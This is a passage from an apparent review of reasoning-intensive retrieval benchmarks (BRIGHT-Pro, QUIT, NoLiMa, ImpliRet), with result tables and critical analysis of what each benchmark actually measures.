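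They also compared LATTICE with the usual arrangement, by having the same language model rerank the first 300 results from BGE-Reasoner's retriever. Reranking did better with little computation, but it levelled off because it cannot recover a document that the retriever has missed. With more computation, LATTICE finished 5.3 points ahead in biology and 0.7 ahead in economics. So the language model could recognise some useful documents that the retriever would never have passed to it.

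LATTICE's scores depend heavily on the language model it uses. On five Stack Exchange subjects, it averaged 10.7 with a Qwen3.5 model of 2 billion parameters, 43.6 with one of 4 billion and 56.7 with one of 27 billion. This increase fits the idea that finding BRIGHT's documents takes inference, although larger models also store more facts about biology and economics. Gemini 3 Flash gave the best results, at about 38 cents per search.

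LATTICE++, which combines LATTICE with BM25 and BGE-Reasoner's retriever, has the highest score in the comparison, 49.1. Scores have improved less on the competition problems, where the task is to find another problem that uses the same technique. The best score on these problems in 2024 was 14.4. LATTICE++ scored 16.2, and an earlier version of DIVER had the highest score in the comparison, 19.1.

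### BRIGHT-Pro: covering each part of the answer

Wei and colleagues note that two systems can have similar nDCG scores and return quite different documents. This can happen on BRIGHT because many of its gold passages are pieces of the same web page. An economics question has an average of 8.0 gold passages from only 1.1 web pages. A retriever that finds several pieces of one page can score well and still miss other facts the answer depends on.

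To address this, Zhao and colleagues revised the Stack Exchange part of BRIGHT as BRIGHT-Pro. For each of 739 questions, an expert listed the separate points a sound answer needs (3.7 on average) and rated their importance. The experts then rechecked the old gold passages and found a fair number only weakly related to the question. They discarded passages that gave no explicit evidence for any point, merged overlapping pieces of the same page, and searched for more documents. A second expert reviewed each question.

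The new score, α-nDCG, rewards variety by counting the first passage on a point in full, the second at half and the third at a quarter. The table compares the new and old scores for some of the thirteen retrievers.

| Retriever | BRIGHT (nDCG@10) | BRIGHT-Pro (α-nDCG@25) |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner | 33.8 | 68.0 |
| DIVER | 28.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 23.7 | 49.5 |
| ReasonIR | 24.4 | 41.0 |
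| BM25 | 14.5 | 40.3 |

The higher numbers on the right do not mean that BRIGHT-Pro is easier for retrievers, because BRIGHT-Pro uses a different scoring formula, counts 25 results instead of 10 and has different gold documents. The retrievers' ranking is more informative. ReasonIR was slightly ahead of the general-purpose Qwen3 retriever on BRIGHT, but it came eleventh of thirteen on BRIGHT-Pro, barely ahead of BM25. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its training, which rewarded finding one good passage per question. That is plausible, but ReasonIR differs from the others in more than its training data, and the BRIGHT score also includes programming and mathematics.

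They trained their own retriever, RTriever-4B, on questions with several complementary passages. It scored 55.3, ahead of general-purpose retrievers twice its size but behind DIVER, which also has 4 billion parameters.

### When an agent does the searching

Zhao and colleagues also gave ten of the retrievers to search agents, which are language models that decide what to search for, read the results and search again. As in BrowseComp-Plus, the agents searched a fixed collection, so only the retriever changed. The test used 175 questions, and GPT-5 graded the final answers from 1 to 5 against a reference based on the experts' points.

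When GPT-5-mini was the agent and made exactly three searches, its answers scored 4.31 with BGE-Reasoner, 4.12 with BM25 and 4.07, the lowest score, with GritLM. These differences are small given how far apart the retrievers were when they searched alone. BM25 improved most noticeably, because the agent's follow-up searches contained concrete keywords for it to match. GPT-4's written-out reasoning had helped BM25 in the same way in 2024.

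The gap almost disappeared when the agent could decide for itself when to stop:

| Agent | Retriever | Searches | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | BGE-Reasoner | 5.10 | 4.43 |
| GPT-5-mini | BM25 | 5.73 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | BGE-Reasoner | 4.14 | 3.99 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | BM25 | 5.21 | 4.01 |

With the better retriever, the agents made at most about one fewer search per question, and their answers did not noticeably improve. An agent can make up for a weak retriever by searching again. It may also be able to give much of the answer without searching, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could. These comparisons don't show how much, because they include no agent without a search tool.

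Retrieval can still decide the outcome in individual cases. In one, GPT-5-mini searched thirteen times with RTriever-4B to answer a question about a plugin for robot simulation. It found neither of the gold documents and wrongly concluded that the plugin was obsolete. In another, twelve searches returned 60 results but only 28 different documents, because the retriever kept returning the same ones however the agent reworded its search, and the agent never reached the two most important points.

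## QUIT: passages of clues that never name the answer

BRIGHT's main score measures how well a system finds useful documents, not how well a reader uses them. Mozafari and colleagues wanted to test a whole RAG system on evidence that never states the answer. They named the task inferential question answering and built QUIT, a benchmark of 7,401 quiz-style questions and 2,405,325 short passages. Each passage combines clues about the answer, as in the Messi example.

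### Where the clues come from

The idea grew out of an earlier experiment in *Exploring Hint Generation Approaches in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Mozafari, Piryani and colleagues, 2024). A language model with 70 billion parameters wrote up to ten hints for each question without seeing the answer, and a much smaller model, T5-3b, answered from them. On the quiz collection TriviaQA, T5 gave the exact answer to 38.5% of questions with the best set of hints and to 25.8% with the top Wikipedia passage retrieved by BM25. Some of that gain may come from the larger model's knowledge, passed to T5 through the hints.

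Most of QUIT's clues come from *TriviaHG* (Mozafari, Jangra and Jatowt, 2024), which has 160,230 hints for 16,645 TriviaQA questions. Microsoft's Copilot, which searches the web, answered each question and, if its answer was right, wrote ten hints. A program deleted hints that shared a word with the answer or were too similar to the question. For example, if a question asks which city houses the headquarters of the International Monetary Fund, a hint that the headquarters "is located in this city" adds no information. Removing hints that resemble the question is sensible for a quiz, but it also creates a mismatch between QUIT's questions and clues.

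The other clues come from *WikiHint* (Mozafari, Gerhold and Jatowt, 2024). For each question, crowdworkers read the Wikipedia article about the answer and wrote five hints. Three judges rejected 1,788 of 2,788 submissions, often because a hint gave the answer away. The final set has 5,000 hints for 1,000 questions.

For QUIT, Mozafari and colleagues discarded every question with a hint that revealed the answer, even in other words. For each remaining question, they kept the five hints that best ruled out wrong answers.

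### How convergence scores a clue

They measured this with a score called convergence, which works as follows:

1. A language model lists up to 20 plausible answers to the question.
2. For each candidate, a model decides whether the hint fits it.
3. If the hint does not fit the correct answer, it scores 0. Otherwise:

convergence = 1 − (number of candidates that fit − 1) / (number of candidates)

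Suppose the question is which US city has a neighbourhood called Little Havana, and the candidates are Houston, Miami and New York. The clue that a woman founded the city fits only Miami, so its convergence is 1 − 0/3 = 1. In the 2024 experiment's worked example, the clue that the city is often at risk from hurricanes counts as fitting only Miami and New York, which gives 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Hurricanes also threaten Houston, and a model that included it would give the clue 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, so the score depends on the judging model's knowledge as well as on the clue.

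Convergence is also only loosely related to people's views of which hints help. WikiHint's crowdworkers ranked their own hints, and convergence scores matched their preferences in only 40.8% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Ties between hints with equal scores may have lowered the figure, since convergence correlated positively (0.37) with the crowdworkers' rankings.

### 325 passages from five clues

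To make passages, Mozafari and colleagues took every possible selection of one to five hints and put each selection in every possible order. The number of passages per question is:

sum over k = 1 to 5 of C(5, k) × k! = 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325

Here C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k hints from five, and k! is the number of ways to order them. There are only 31 different sets of hints, so most of the 325 passages repeat another passage's hints in a different order. The passages average 59 words.

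To exclude questions that a model could answer from memory, QUIT's development and test sets include only questions that six small models all failed to answer without a passage. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 17,203 questions left after the earlier filter, about 3,100 met this condition. The training set instead uses questions that at least one model could answer. According to the project's code page, DataScienceUIBK's *Inferential Question Answering (Inferential QA)*, the final benchmark has 4,811 training, 862 development and 1,728 test questions.

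This filter is one of QUIT's strengths. It keeps these six models' test scores close to zero without a passage, so nearly every right answer they give with one depends on the clues. But a stronger model may know many of the answers already, so testing one on QUIT requires running it without passages first.

Three of the six models also supplied the relevance labels. Each answered every question from each of the passages written for it, and a passage counted as fully relevant if at least one model answered correctly. The question's other passages counted as partially relevant, and passages written for other questions counted as irrelevant. Four people checked the answers that an automatic judge had accepted in the development and test sets.

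These labels depend on the knowledge stored in three small models, and a better model might well answer from a "partially relevant" passage. The rule for irrelevant passages can also mislabel some of them. If two questions both have the answer "France", the clues about France written for the first count as irrelevant to the second, even though they describe the right country. This would make retrievers look somewhat worse than they are, depending on how many answers recur.

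### Retrievers rarely find the clues

Five retrievers searched three collections for passages that answer the test questions: QUIT's own passages, the web passages of MS MARCO, and Wikipedia. The table shows Hit@100. A passage counts as correct only if a labelling model could answer the question from it.

| Retriever | QUIT | MS MARCO | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.57% | 63.08% | 88.25% |
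| ColBERT | 20.21% | 68.63% | 92.94% |
| Contriever | 22.54% | 66.72% | 90.80% |
| DPR | 23.74% | 58.04% | 80.32% |
| BGE | 30.23% | 71.93% | 94.33% |

BM25 relies on shared words and finds almost nothing in QUIT. The other four retrievers do better, but even BGE fails on about 70% of the questions. In their discussion, Mozafari and colleagues compare BGE's 30.23% with ColBERT's 68.63% and 92.94%. The gap is slightly wider when all three figures are BGE's.

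Hit@100 exaggerates the difference between the collections. A retriever that mistakes one person for another in QUIT can fill all hundred places with reordered clues about the wrong person, whereas a hundred Wikipedia results are all different passages. Looking further down the list therefore helps much less in QUIT. BGE's hit rate there rises from 12.85% for the first result to 30.23% for the first hundred, while in MS MARCO it rises from 27.55% to 71.93%, so the gap between the two collections grows from 15 points to 42.

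Mozafari and colleagues find it notable that QUIT has such a low hit rate although its "retrieved passages" include 289,660 fully relevant ones. But a single retriever returning a hundred passages for each of 1,728 questions would return only 172,800. The larger number probably counts every fully relevant passage available for the test questions, or about 168 per question. Having that many available doesn't help if the retriever returns passages about something else.

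### What a retriever would have to know

The paper attributes the gap to the difference between answer-containing and answer-supporting passages, though the loss of word overlap could also explain it.

QUIT's clues can also lack any link to the question. One example question in the prompt for the readers is which country Édouard Daladier became prime minister of in 1933. The clues describe a country in northwestern Europe whose capital is Paris and whose currency is the euro, but don't mention Daladier. To find this passage from the question, a retriever has to connect Daladier with France, so it more or less needs the answer already. A Wikipedia passage about Daladier would contain that connection.

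Adding the word "France" to the clues would therefore do little for a retriever that can't make the connection. It would still need a sentence that links the country to the question. In BRIGHT's example of the sprouting logs, a retriever can get from the question to the page on plant tissue by reasoning about growth. But reasoning about the words "prime minister" and "1933" leads to France only if the system already knows who Daladier was, and six language models had just failed to produce the answers to QUIT's test questions from memory. A low retrieval score on such questions may reflect a lack of stored knowledge as much as a lack of inference.

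This would also help explain the mixed results of further training. Training on one set of questions can teach a retriever what clue passages look like, but not the particular facts that a different set of questions needs. After training on QUIT, DPR returned at least one of a question's own fully or partially relevant passages in the top five results for 28.07% of questions, up from 21.18%. For ColBERT, that share rose by less than three percentage points, and nDCG@10 fell from 16.14% to 13.00%.

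### From finding the clues to answering

Three readers then answered from the retrieved passages. The best system without outside help used BGE as the retriever and MonoT5 as the reranker, and combined the clues in the top five passages. The table shows exact-match scores for this system and two conditions that assume outside help.

| Passages given to the reader | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
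|---|---|---|---|
| BGE's results | 4.11% | 13.14% | 9.61% |
| BGE's results, reranked by MonoT5 | 4.98% | 15.34% | 12.38% |
| All the question's own passages, reranked by MonoT5 | 20.25% | 50.41% | 34.32% |
| Any one of the question's 325 passages may succeed | 40.68% | 90.16% | 62.50% |

In the third row, retrieval is perfect and the reranker only has to choose among passages about the right answer. A version of MonoT5 trained on QUIT raised Gemma's score in this setting to 51.10%. In the last row, the reader tries every passage separately, and the question counts as answered if any attempt is right.

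The paper's conclusion describes "inference-based reasoning" as a major bottleneck, while on the code page the team calls retrieval "the dominant bottleneck". The results better support the code page. After reranking, the first five results included at least one of the question's own passages for 29.46% of questions. Gemma answered 15.34% of all questions correctly, equivalent to 52% of that share and close to its 50.41% accuracy with perfect retrieval. These results are consistent with the system finding the right clues about three times in ten and Gemma then answering correctly about half the time.

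The other half is harder to explain. Mozafari and colleagues blame the reranker, because the 90.16% seems to show that Gemma could answer nearly everything if it received the right passage. But this figure is the best of up to 325 tries. A reader that was right only 7% of the time on each of the 31 different selections of clues would, if the tries were independent, still succeed at least once on 1 − 0.93³¹, or about 89%, of the questions. Gemma's tries overlap heavily, so its success rate per passage must be well above 7%, but the example shows that a best-of-many score can be high even when single attempts rarely succeed.

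To match this upper figure, a reranker would have to predict which wording and order of the clues would lead Gemma to the right answer. If Gemma succeeds with one order of five clues and fails with another, the failure is at least partly due to Gemma. Gemma's accuracy with all five clues in one fixed order would be a more useful upper figure.

The rerankers tended to favour passages with three clues, whereas the readers did best with five, which is some evidence that the rerankers did not put the most useful passages first. MonoT5 scored 82.95% on nDCG@10 when retrieval was perfect, but every candidate in that test was at least partially relevant, so no order could score very low.

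However, ranking can't explain all of the loss. Llama 3.2 1B failed on 59% of the questions with every one of their passages, and Qwen did on 37.5%, so no reranker could have helped on those questions. Gemma's 90.16% suggests that it usually had the knowledge to produce the answer under some conditions. On balance, finding the passages causes the largest loss, and the rest comes from some mixture of ranking, recognition and unstable answers.

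### Recognising what the clues describe

A reader given the clues about France doesn't have to infer anything about Daladier either. It can recognise the country and see that the question asks for one. Another example in the prompt asks in which season the shrub *Mahonia japonica* flowers. The clues mention snow, Christmas and hibernating animals but nothing about the plant, so the reader has to trust that the season they describe, winter, is the answer.

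All six examples in the prompt follow this pattern. If the rest of QUIT is similar, a model can name the thing the clues describe and ignore everything in the question except the type of answer required. Sugawara and colleagues' method for SQuAD would test this by giving readers the clues and only the first few words of the question. If they did almost as well as with the full question, the task would be closer to solving riddles than to using evidence to answer a question.

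Solving riddles still takes some inference, because each clue rules out candidates and the reader has to find one that satisfies them all. It also depends on having heard of the answer. In a test for TriviaHG, six people could answer 19 of 100 questions without hints and 67 with them. With hints, they correctly answered 96% of questions whose answers had heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, 78% for moderately viewed pages and 36% for little-viewed ones. Mozafari and colleagues took this to mean that good hints are harder to write for obscure answers. People's knowledge is probably just as important, since a list of facts about something doesn't reveal its name to someone who has never heard of it.

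QUIT's filter removes questions that a model could answer unaided, but it does not remove this dependence on memory. A model may know a great deal about France and still not connect it with Daladier. The clues may also help a model recall a fact that the question alone did not bring up. A wrong answer could therefore come from not knowing the person described, failing to combine the clues, or disregarding a passage that never addresses the question, and the exact-match score does not distinguish between these causes.

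### One reasoning model, told not to reason

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that "reasoning-oriented" models are no solution, because Gemma 3 4B beat Qwen 3 8B, which has twice as many parameters. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one reasoning model, and the test of reasoning was not fair. In the prompt, they told every model to give only a few words, with no "explanations, reasoning, or full sentences", and to write "NO ANSWER" if it couldn't guess the answer from the context. A cautious model might often write "NO ANSWER" when the clues have no visible link to the question.

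Exact match also penalises right answers in unexpected forms. The effect is probably small, because the benchmark accepts alternative wordings that the labelling models produced and the judges approved. But Qwen's low score could still come from its knowledge, caution, phrasing or reasoning, and the experiment provides no way to tell which.

Llama 3.1 8B did better than both on similar questions in the follow-up study described below. It is not a reasoning model, but it knows more trivia than either, which again suggests that knowledge strongly influences these scores. None of these results is evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than any tested here.

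### Which benchmarks assume that the passage states the answer?

Mozafari and colleagues present QUIT as the first benchmark to test complete question-answering systems on indirect evidence alone. They group SQuAD, Natural Questions and BoolQ as benchmarks whose passages state the answer. They argue that HotpotQA, DROP, StrategyQA and BRIGHT rest on the same assumption, even though these are meant to test reasoning.

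For HotpotQA this is mostly right, apart from some comparison questions. For the other three, their makers' own definitions contradict it:

- DROP has many questions whose answers have to be calculated, although others have an answer to copy. In a sample of 350 questions, Dua and colleagues found that 28.8% needed subtraction and 16.5% needed counting.
- StrategyQA has paragraphs that answer the steps of a question, and leaves the last step to the reader.
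- BRIGHT's gold documents, Su and colleagues write, "only provide useful information to help users derive an answer".

In their survey, Wei and colleagues likewise define this kind of retrieval by "latent inferential links" between a question and its documents. That definition would make little sense if the documents simply stated the answers.

Read more generously, the claim may mean that the passages in these benchmarks state all the facts the reader has to combine. That would be true of many DROP questions and of StrategyQA's retrieval steps. But it would also be true of QUIT, whose clues state facts about France in plain words. If anything, QUIT's evidence is less complete, because the fact that connects the clues to the question is missing.

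There are good reasons to use QUIT that don't depend on the claim about earlier work. None of its passages contains the answer, whereas some of DROP's do. Its answers are names and short phrases, so guessing rarely works, unlike on StrategyQA's yes/no questions. It also scores the retriever, the reranker and the reader on the same questions, while BRIGHT focuses on retrieval.

### Choosing better clues

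In May 2026, Mozafari and colleagues published *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions*, which leaves out retrieval and asks which clues help a reader most. They took 2,000 TriviaHG questions with about nine hints each and formed passages from every selection of three, four or five hints. For each question, they kept the ten passages with the highest average convergence and the ten with the lowest. They did the same with cosine similarity, a measure of how close the question and the hints are in meaning. Six small models answered from these passages, with the following exact-match scores:

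| Model | High convergence | Low convergence | High similarity | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.10% | 25.37% | 26.48% | 29.44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.72% | 33.11% | 36.80% | 38.29% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 46.87% | 38.10% | 45.45% | 39.72% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60.61% | 53.20% | 60.26% | 53.80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.58% | 57.15% | 62.47% | 60.47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.93% | 73.07% | 78.25% | 74.92% |

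Every model did better with high-convergence clues than with low-convergence ones, by 5.7 to 8.8 points. The two smallest models did worse with clues that resembled the question than with clues that did not. This is reasonable evidence that a clue's power to exclude wrong answers affects how well a model answers.

The paper also reports that selection by convergence is substantially better than selection by similarity. That holds for the two smallest models, where the advantages are 4.6 and 4.9 points, but for the other four the advantage is between 0.35 and 2.1 points.

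The comparison also favours convergence because computing it requires the correct answer, whereas cosine similarity uses only the question and the hint. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than any of the readers, judged whether each hint fitted the answer, and hints that did not fit scored 0. Some low-convergence passages may therefore contain false or misleading clues, so part of the improvement could come from avoiding those clues. A working system doesn't know the answer in advance, so it could not select passages by convergence in this form, although its developers might train another model to predict the score.

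A second experiment changed the order of the clues. Putting the most convergent clues first raised scores by at most 1.5 points over the reverse order, and often by less than half a point. Mozafari and colleagues take this as a sign that models attend more to what comes early. But with high-convergence clues, models scored at least 4 points lower in both orders than in the first experiment, which used the same kind of passages. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 71.15% and 71.00% in the two orders, compared with 78.93% before. This unexplained difference is much larger than the effect of order, so the small gain from putting the most convergent clues first is weak evidence that models favor early text.

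The follow-up also dropped QUIT's safeguard against models answering from memory. Its questions come from TriviaQA, which small models can often answer without a passage, and it reports no scores for that condition. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) and *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) provide rough substitutes for those scores, since both tested some of the same models on TriviaQA without passages.

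| Model | With high-convergence clues | Memory alone, *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* | Memory alone, *Beyond Math and Code* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.6% | 51% | not tested |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60.6% | 54% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.9% | 69% | 74.7% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different TriviaQA questions and scoring rules. Exact match is stricter than the rule in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, which accepts answers close in meaning to the reference. Still, Llama 3.1 8B may have gained only 4 to 10 points from the best clues, and by one of the two estimates Qwen 3 8B gained nothing. The differences between high and low convergence are still real, because memory was equally available in both conditions. But the 78.9% doesn't measure how accurately Llama infers answers from clues, since it could probably have answered most of those questions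 without them.

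## NoLiMa and ImpliRet: the answer is present but the wording does not match

Unlike QUIT's clues, the texts in NoLiMa and ImpliRet contain the answer's words. But the question's wording gives little help in finding them, so a system has to infer which words are the answer.

### The opera house in Dresden

NoLiMa, by Modarressi and colleagues, adapts a common test of long-text reading called the needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks about it. The question usually repeats words from the needle, but in NoLiMa it does not. One needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The answer is Yuki, because the opera house is in Dresden. A two-step version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, so the reader also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony.

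NoLiMa has 58 question-needle pairs. It places each pair's needle at 26 positions in each of five filler texts taken from books, which gives 58 × 5 × 26 = 7,540 tests at every text length.

Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models advertised as supporting at least 128,000 tokens. Most did well on texts of up to 1,000 tokens, but 11 scored less than half as high at 32,000 tokens as they had on the short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 97.3% to 42.7%. The later GPT-4.1 fell less, from 97.0% to 79.8%.

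The short-text scores show that missing knowledge can't explain the long-text errors, because a model that answers nearly every question in a short text must know where the opera house is and be able to use that fact. Modarressi and colleagues attribute these errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier words of a text when it produces the next one. A word that appears in both the question and the text attracts attention easily. Without such a word, the link from "Dresden" to "Semper Opera House" is weaker, and in a longer text more words compete with it.

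Models that reason at length before answering also did worse on longer texts. On the ten hardest pairs, their scores fell from almost perfect in short texts to below 50% at 32,000 tokens.

### Putting the matching words back

To check that wording was the cause, Modarressi and colleagues restored the match in two ways. In one, they asked directly which character lives next to the Semper Opera House. Accuracy stayed close to perfect even at 32,000 tokens, with the same needle, filler and answer. So NoLiMa was not hard simply because the answer was in a long text.

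However, the direct question removes the inference as well as the mismatch. The other version keeps the question about Dresden and adds four characters' names to choose from, including Yuki's. Answering still requires knowing where the opera house is, but the question now shares a word with the needle. Accuracy was again much higher than in the original version, which is fairly good evidence that the models could make the inference and had mostly failed to find the sentence. The test is imperfect because a guess among four names is right a quarter of the time and there are only four characters to check.

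NoLiMa also added an irrelevant sentence that contained the question's key word. This lowered accuracy further, much as the sentence about Tadakatsu misled systems on SQuAD.

Scores from November 2026 show a similar contrast between benchmarks. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two small models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, which hides a SQuAD paragraph among other paragraphs.

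| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B on QA-1 | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B on QA-1 | 85.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B on NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |

Both models lost about a ninth of their QA-1 score as the text grew. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B lost about half its score and Qwen3-4B lost nearly all of it. The two tests differ in more than wording, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the direct questions. The paper's method changes how a model encodes word positions, depending on the question, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. The method adds no facts about opera houses, so the model must already have contained enough information to answer many of the questions it had been getting wrong.

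### What length does by itself

NoLiMa's long texts give models more places to search, but length can also lower accuracy by itself. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming and put filler between the facts and the question. They separately tested whether models could recite the problems word for word. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

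They then made the filler progressively less distracting:

1. Essays, which are ordinary prose on unrelated subjects.
2. Blank space, which contains nothing to confuse with the evidence.
3. Masked filler, which the model cannot attend to at all. The only thing left of it is a greater distance between the facts and the question.

Accuracy still fell in the third condition. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score dropped from 86.1% to 66.5% on school mathematics and from 62.8% to 41.7% on general knowledge. When Du and colleagues moved the facts next to the question and put the blank space before both, accuracy still dropped by up to 20 points.

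So a model may find the sentence about Yuki in a long text and still fail to connect it with Dresden. The direct questions can't rule this out, because answering them doesn't require that connection. The four-name version is a better check because it still requires the inference in a text of the same length, and its high scores suggest that length alone was not the main problem.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on mathematics and 1.0 on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on mathematics. GPT-4o's drop of about 30 points on NoLiMa at a similar length is therefore probably mostly a failure to find the needle. For small open models, it is harder to separate this failure from the effect of length. Running NoLiMa with blank space instead of books would help, because the needle would be the only sentence to find.

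Du and colleagues propose having the model recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the context, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method is less promising for NoLiMa, where the model has to find the relevant sentence before it can recite it.

### Newer models and longer texts

Banerjee and colleagues adapted NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters, roughly 240,000 tokens. They used two facts, that a character is vegan or that a character is lactose intolerant, each in two wordings and at four positions, for 16 cases per length. The one-step question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals, and the two-step question asks who cannot eat Brandade. The table shows how many of the 16 each model got right when the prompt asked for only the answer.

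| Model | One step, 100,000 characters | One step, 1 million | Two steps, 100,000 characters | Two steps, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

GPT-5 had almost no trouble at seven times the length at which most models failed in early 2025. But the test used only two underlying facts, both about food, so it is only weak evidence that GPT-5 could do the same with other subjects, such as opera houses. The accuracy of GLM-5.2, an open model from 2026, still fell steeply as the text got longer. Gemini 3 Flash got only 11 of the two-step questions right even at 10,000 characters, so length was not the reason for its errors.

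Banerjee and colleagues compared a prompt that asks for up to three sentences of reasoning with one that asks for the answer and the lines that support it. On average, the reasoning prompt raised two-step accuracy by 27.2 points and one-step accuracy by 8.5. The prompts differ in format too, but a reasoning prompt that also required citations still raised two-step accuracy by 12.3 points, so some two-step errors came from having to answer immediately.

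In another version, the text also states what the food is made of, so the model doesn't need to remember it. GLM-5.2 averaged 79% on this version. With the same style of prompt but without that sentence, it averaged 54% in texts of up to 100,000 characters. The improvement could come from the fact the sentence supplies or from the word "Brandade" in it, which gives the model something to match.

When the added sentence was false (for example, that falafel contains lamb), the models' average accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 69.2%. Their answers mostly followed the text even when it contradicted what the models had learned in training.

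### The bag that costs $1,600

In NoLiMa, a single sentence in the whole text has anything to do with the question. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *ImpliRet*, instead surround the right document with others of exactly the same kind. Their questions are short and simple, and the inference lies in the documents:

- **Arithmetic:** The question asks which bag costs $1,600. The document says that the Prada bag costs $2,000 and the Gucci bag is 20% cheaper, so the answer is Gucci.
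- **World knowledge:** The question asks who was in the UK, and the document says that Lenna was at Big Ben.
- **Time:** The question asks about 6 October 2024. A message dated 13 October mentions something that happened seven days ago.

In BRIGHT, a language model can often help the retriever by reasoning about the question before the search, but this is much less useful here. A model that sees "$1,600" in the question can't infer a price of $2,000 and a discount of 20%, because many other pairs of numbers give the same result. The retriever, or whoever prepares the collection for it, would have to work out the discounted price from the document before the search.

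A language model wrote the 9,000 documents, half as chats and half as forum posts, and a second model checked that each contained enough information to recover the intended fact. Wei and colleagues warn that benchmarks made this way can contain invented details that limited checking misses. The advantage is that the benchmark's designers can control the documents so that each question has exactly one right document.

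Six retrievers each searched pools of 1,500 documents. These are their average nDCG@10 scores, out of 100:

| Retriever | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Dragon+ | 14.9 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 14.5 |
| Contriever | 14.3 |
| ColBERT v2 | 14.3 |
| ReasonIR | 13.6 |
| BM25 | 12.2 |

The best scores are almost exactly what a retriever would get by finding the right conversation and then guessing. The documents come in sets of 30 that share a main speaker or a forum thread. If a retriever put the right set first but ordered it at random, its expected score would be:

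(1/30) × (sum over i = 1 to 10 of 1 / log₂(i + 1)) = 4.54 / 30 ≈ 0.151

The average score is 15.1 out of 100. ReasonIR scored 27.2 on landmarks in forum posts, so it apparently made some of the connections needed there, but it scored 5.7 on prices in chats, well below the guessing level. Overall, the retrievers showed little sign of working out prices or dates.

### Thirty documents at once

Taghavi and colleagues also gave the documents to language models, always including the one needed to answer the question. They scored each reply by the share of the reference answer's words it contained.

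| Reader | Right document only | 10 documents | 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 92.7 | 79.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.1 | 35.1 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.9 | 23.2 | 10.7 |

All three could usually make the inference from a single document. With 30 documents, GPT-4.1 scored 9.3 on arithmetic, not far above the 3.3 expected from picking a document at random.

Length is unlikely to be the main reason. Thirty forum posts come to about 4,500 tokens and thirty chats to about 15,000, and GPT-4.1 still scored 84.9% on NoLiMa at 16,000 tokens. The search in ImpliRet requires more inference. A reader looking for the vegan in NoLiMa can ignore nearly all of the filler, while one looking for the $1,600 bag in ImpliRet may have to work out several prices before finding the right one. That probably explains why o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, did so much better. Even so,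 its score on dates fell from 73.9 with ten documents to 14.9 with thirty.

### Is the bottleneck retrieval or reading?

Banerjee and colleagues claim in their study's title that the bottleneck is retrieval, not reading. The claim rests mainly on 50 MultiHop-RAG questions about news articles. In one condition, the model received every article containing a needed fact, plus 20 others. In the other, it received the ten passages a retriever ranked highest from all 609 articles. GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly with the articles and 60% with the passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% and 48%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 78% and 44%.

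A gap this large suggests that the readers got many questions wrong because evidence was missing. Banerjee and colleagues caution that the two conditions are not directly comparable, because one supplies the right articles and the other requires searching for them. The ten passages contained all the needed facts for only 28% of the questions, yet GPT-5 answered 60% correctly. It must have answered at least 32% of the questions correctly from partial evidence, memory or guessing, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how well it reads.

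One measure of how hard the search can be in the NoLiMa texts is the number of top-ranked lines a system would have to keep to never lose a line it needs. For this count, a text of a million characters was split into 5,671 lines.

| Ranking method | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 307 | 1,061 |
| Similarity of meaning | 104 | 920 |
| Similarity, then a reranker | 1 | 149 |

These are worst cases, set by the hardest question of each type. For one-step questions, the reranker always put the vegan or lactose-intolerant character first. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the larger numbers for two-step questions to needing two sentences, one about the character and one about the food. But the food sentence should be easy to find because it repeats a word from the question, such as "Brandade", so the lack of a shared word in the character sentence may matter more than the number of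 sentences.

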